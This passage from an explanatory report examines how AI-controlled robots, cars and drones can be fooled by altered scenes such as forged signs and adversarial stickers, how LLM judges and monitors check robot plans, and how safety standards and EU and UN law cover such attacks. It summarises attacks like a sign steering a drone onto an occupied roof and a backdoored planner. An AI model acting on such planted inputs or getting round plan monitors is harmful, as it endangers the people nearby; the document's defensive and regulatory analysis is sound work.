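| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these three models, judging each step separately caught about as many attacks as judging whole plans, but raised more false alarms. The judges flagged harmless actions seen in isolation, such as walking towards a bin, and wasteful ones, such as throwing away clean towels. PROTEA was more useful with three weaker judges, all of which it substantially improved. When these judges read whole plans, Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7% of the malicious ones, Mixtral 8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. None of the six models was a leading one in late 2026, so newer judges may do better.

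The share of alarms that are correct depends on how many of the plans are malicious, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. If half the plans in a test were malicious, Grok-3-mini's PROTEA figures would mean that the judge stopped about 43% of harmless plans. In a home where one plan in 1,000 was malicious, it would raise about 427 false alarms for each real attack. By the same calculation, GPT-OSS-120B reading whole plans would stop about 3% of harmless ones and raise about 33 false alarms for each attack. Neither rate comes from a real home, but even the lower one would annoy an owner whose robot carried out 30 plans a day, because the robot would refuse a harmless plan about once a day.

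Gadget quotes Shiqi Zhang, who helped develop PROTEA, as calling it "reasonably accurate", which seems fair for the attacks it was designed to catch. The team assumed that someone had compromised the planner, as in the backdoor study by some of the same researchers, but that the judge and the robot's description of its surroundings could be trusted. A misleading label can make that description wrong. If a sticker has made the robot record bleach as juice, a plan to pour juice into a glass will look harmless at every step. A checker that examined the scene directly would need evidence the sticker couldn't change, such as a record of where the bottle came from.

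Formal rules are another way to check plans. Altaweel and colleagues describe RoboGuard (2025), which applies general safety rules to the objects around a particular robot and removes unsafe parts of its plan. Such rules are more predictable than a language model's judgement, but someone has to write them, and they too depend on the robot detecting the objects around it correctly.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is harder still to check because it may produce neither a written plan for a checker to read nor a distance estimate for a perception contract to limit. Only 36 of the 61 defence records that Liu and colleagues collected directly concern robots controlled by large models. Their survey lists finding new ways to observe what happens inside VLAs as an open problem. Until researchers find them, the most practical protection is a monitor that checks the movement commands against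 its own sensors, including while the robot carries out a chunk of movements.

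## Standards, safety cases and law

Standards and laws determine whether a manufacturer has to install such a monitor, or even consider that someone might put up a forged sign. A standard is a published method that companies can usually choose whether to follow, unless a law or a customer requires it. Safety standards mostly deal with accidents and security standards with hacking, so neither may cover an attack that alters the scene in front of the camera.

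### A misleading sign between two standards

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing in them is broken. For example, a working camera may fail to make out a stop sign against a low sun. ISO (2022) also describes an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a car ahead and brakes. A carmaker that follows the standard looks for such situations and reduces the risk from them.

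If a prankster had put up that sign to make cars brake, the camera would record the same picture and the car would brake just as hard. But the standard doesn't apply to "cybersecurity threats", or to deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It covers foreseeable misuse, including by other road users, but its definition of misuse excludes use intended to cause harm.

ISO 21448 leaves attacks on a vehicle's "security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard used for the drone ratings discussed earlier. That standard, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces. A roadside sign is none of these, but someone could argue that a camera lens is an interface, and the standard's scope statement doesn't settle whether it is.

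| Why a car misses a stop sign | ISO 21448 (safety) | ISO/SAE 21434 (security) |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun behind the sign | Covered | Not an attack |
| Stickers computed to fool the detector | Covers the model's weakness but excludes the attack | Unclear, since the attacker touches no electronics |
| A laser aimed at the camera | Excluded as an attack | Probably covered, since the camera is a component |
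| A tampered software update | Excluded as an attack | Covered |

An engineer who considers only accidents can reasonably ignore the chance of dirt forming a pattern that hides a sign from a particular detector, but an attacker can print that pattern.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in. A manufacturer can't solve the problem of forged signs by excluding streets that have them from its car's domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that someone, by default the automated system itself, has to keep the car from operating outside its domain. To stay within a domain that excludes forged signs, the car would first have to recognise one.

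The scope of ISO 21448 excludes attacks, but its method could be applied to them. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) follows the standard's cycle of specifying a function, looking for hazards and modifying the design. It uses this cycle to examine which parts of a system would fail if an attacker compromised some of the sensors.

Two other documents narrow the gap. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car safety standards to AI components. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by faults or wrong outputs, which would include misreading a sign with stickers on it, but its scope statement doesn't mention attackers. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the maker to write a safety case and lists topics the case must address, including security. It sets no pass mark, so the maker and the assessor must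 decide how much attention to give forged signs.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires of carmakers

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is binding in the countries that apply it, including EU members. To get a new type of vehicle approved there, a carmaker has to carry out an "exhaustive" assessment of its cybersecurity risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protections. It also has to report to the approval authority at least once a year, including on new attacks.

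An annex lists the threats that every assessment must cover, but the list does not include altered signs or any other changes to the scenery. The table below gives the closest entries.

| Listed threat | Listed protection | Help against a forged sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting information from an untrusted source | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | None, because light carries no signature |
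| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | None, because the attacker needs no remote access |
| Manipulating what a sensor collects, for example with a magnet | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | None, because anyone may stand in a street |
| Falsifying a vehicle's driving data | Compare data from different sources | Some, if the second source is independent |

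The maker also has to consider "any other relevant risk", and to find another protection if the listed one isn't relevant or sufficient. An authority could refuse to approve a car whose maker had ignored forged signs. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and the maker could argue that a printed sign doesn't threaten any component. This argument would be weak for a laser aimed at the camera, but stronger for a sign that the camera records accurately.

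In April 2026, the UK proposed changes to the annex. The summary in *UN R155* (2026), from the vehicle regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists false messages, malicious code, denial of service and unauthorised access, but doesn't mention altered scenes.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements. One version is a UN Regulation, like Regulation 155. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that the Regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

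The second version, a Global Technical Regulation, has no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each signatory, including the United States, is expected to start adding some or all of it to its national rules. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

Both drafts rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. Japan's representative explained this in March, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

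NHTSA's summary of the global version lists requirements for driving, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after release. It has no separate item for deliberate attacks, which regulators seem to leave to Regulation 155. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal for companies to report "any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" (an ECU is one of the car's onboard computers). But if a forged sign makes a driverless car brake on a motorway, the car's computers are working normally, so the company might report an ordinary safety incident, or nothing if nobody was hurt. Regulators would then have no count of such attacks.

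The guidance on interpreting the new rules could still fix this for cars with one sentence requiring the safety case to cover deliberately altered scenes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), a restructured draft was due to go to a UN working party in September 2026.

### Robot arms and drones

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and it doesn't cover household ones. The 2025 revision added requirements on cybersecurity where it affects safety, but these are better suited to a hacked controller than to a misleading note that a robot's camera sees on a sorting table. The standard's main protections don't depend on how a robot interprets a scene. They include fences, as well as protective stops and limits on speed and force that are enforced by highly reliable control circuits. With these in place, a misleading note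 shouldn't make an arm hit a worker at full speed, but it could still make the arm put fruit in the wrong basket or pour bleach into a glass.

For drones, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024. EASA asks applicants to identify security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to AI, which would include a sign that misleads a landing system. But the guidance isn't binding, and it covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. A delivery drone that chooses its own landing spot seems to belong to a more autonomous level, which EASA left for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles and planned work, but no specific requirements for drone makers on altered scenes.

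### Three EU laws

The AI Act mentions this kind of attack most directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the maker's measures must address adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording isn't limited to digital inputs, so it covers a printed patch and probably a board with false text. It fits a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet less well, because the car correctly detects the cone.

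However, Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars or drones. The European Commission only has to take it into account when writing new rules under vehicle and aviation law. The Act as passed in 2024 did apply Article 15 directly to machinery, including industrial robots, but only where the AI performs a safety function and the product needs an outside assessment. Negotiators of the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, disagreed over whether it should still apply directly to machinery, so robot makers should rely on the amended text.

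The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as machines, 2 August 2028.

| Law | Main duties apply from | Closest wording to an altered scene | Mostly outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Adversarial examples | Cars and drones |
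| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" | Cars and aircraft, including drones |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027, with some reporting since September 2026 | Protection of data, commands and software | Cars and certified drones |

The Machinery Regulation may do more than the AI Act to make robot makers consider altered scenes. It applies earlier, and it requires control systems to withstand malicious attempts that lead to a hazardous situation, without limiting these to attempts made through a computer or network. Published research also makes such attacks easier to foresee. *CHAI* describes signs aimed at drones and cars, so the maker of a robot that reads signs would struggle to argue that a false one was unforeseeable. However, the duty applies only where it suits the circumstances and risks, and it does not cover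 attacks that create no hazard, such as one that only sends a parcel to the wrong shelf.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to other devices or networks. Its requirements would apply to the flaws that exposed DJI and Shark vacuums to strangers, but it's less clear that they oblige a maker to consider a sticker designed to fool the camera. A product that meets the requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, if the maker's declaration shows that the product has the level of protection Article 15 requires. An assessor should therefore check whether the declaration covers adversarial examples or only passwords and updates.

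### One branch of a safety case

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the UN rules, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A safety case has three parts: a claim about the machine, the evidence (test results, proofs and records), and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

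A safety case for a delivery drone might include the claim that a sign will not cause the drone to land on an occupied roof. Suppose a vision-language model chooses the roof, and a separate detector that can't read looks for people. The argument could be that the drone lands only if the model chooses the roof and the detector finds nobody there, so a sign would have to defeat both.

| What has to be true | Evidence that exists | Evidence that is missing |
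|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the signs an attacker would use | Signs from published studies | A definition of every sign that could plausibly appear |
| A sign rarely changes the model's choice | GPT-4o without a defence chose the crowded roof 71% of the time in *CHAI*, but the defence from Chang and colleagues rejected the sign | Tests on the drone's own model, with signs redesigned to beat the defence |
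| The detector finds people even with a sign present | Ordinary tests of person detection | Tests with signs and patches on the roof, from each height and at dusk |
| One object doesn't fool both | None for this design | A count of how often both fail together |
| The detector can stop the landing in time | A proof about the controller that assumes correct detections | A limit on the detector's errors during an attack |
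| The drone has somewhere else to go | Amazon's account of drones that look for another spot | Tests with several blocked sites and a low battery |

Suppose the sign misleads the model on 71% of approaches, as in *CHAI*, and the detector misses the people on 1%. If the failures are independent, the drone lands on the occupied roof this often:

0.71 × 0.01 ≈ 0.7%

But the 1% comes from tests without signs. If an attacker added a pattern that made the detector miss people on half of all approaches, the result would be 0.71 × 0.5, or about 36%. The maker could make the model much better at rejecting signs and still not know which figure was closer to the truth. It would learn more by testing the detector with hostile objects on the roof.

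The maker also chooses which claims to include. A safety case that omits signs can look as complete as one that covers them, so an assessor has to look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

### Whether the duty is premature

A manufacturer could fairly object that a legal duty to resist altered scenes is premature, because there is no accepted test for it. The choice of test matters a great deal, since published attacks succeeded far less often on commercial cars than in the original papers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds that the existing standard, ISO 21448, is incomplete even for accidents. The standard suggests breaking down an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets that engineers can verify for each component, but it is vague about how to do that.

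Attacks make the calculation harder. ISO suggests that a maker can derive an acceptable accident rate from traffic statistics. With attackers, the total also depends on what other people decide to do:

dangerous events per km = accidental events per km + forged signs per km × chance that a sign succeeds

A laboratory can estimate how often a forged sign will fool a car, but no one can know in advance how many forged signs the car will meet. If it met one every million kilometres and 10% of them worked, they would cause an average of one dangerous event every 10 million kilometres. If that were the highest acceptable rate, there would be no room for dangerous events from any other cause.

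A badly designed test could make robots less safe. If it used only misleading signs, a robot could get a perfect score by ignoring all writing, as GPT-5 nearly did without a defence in Chang and colleagues' study. The European Commission had a related concern. It proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready.

A company can still consider an attack when there is no pass mark. Under Regulation 155, the maker already assesses the risks, chooses protections and tests them, and an authority decides whether that is enough. The UN rules on automated driving also rely on a safety case, and the motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls them the beginning of an evolving framework. Waiting for tests also has a drawback, because cars sold before the tests exist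 may stay on the road for well over a decade.

This reply is a convincing argument for requiring makers to write down a threat model that includes altered scenes, test against an attacker who knows the defences, and report the results along with any false stops. Makers could do all of this now. The reply is much less convincing as an argument for capping the success rate of forged signs at, say, 5%, because a maker could meet that limit by choosing weak signs for the test.
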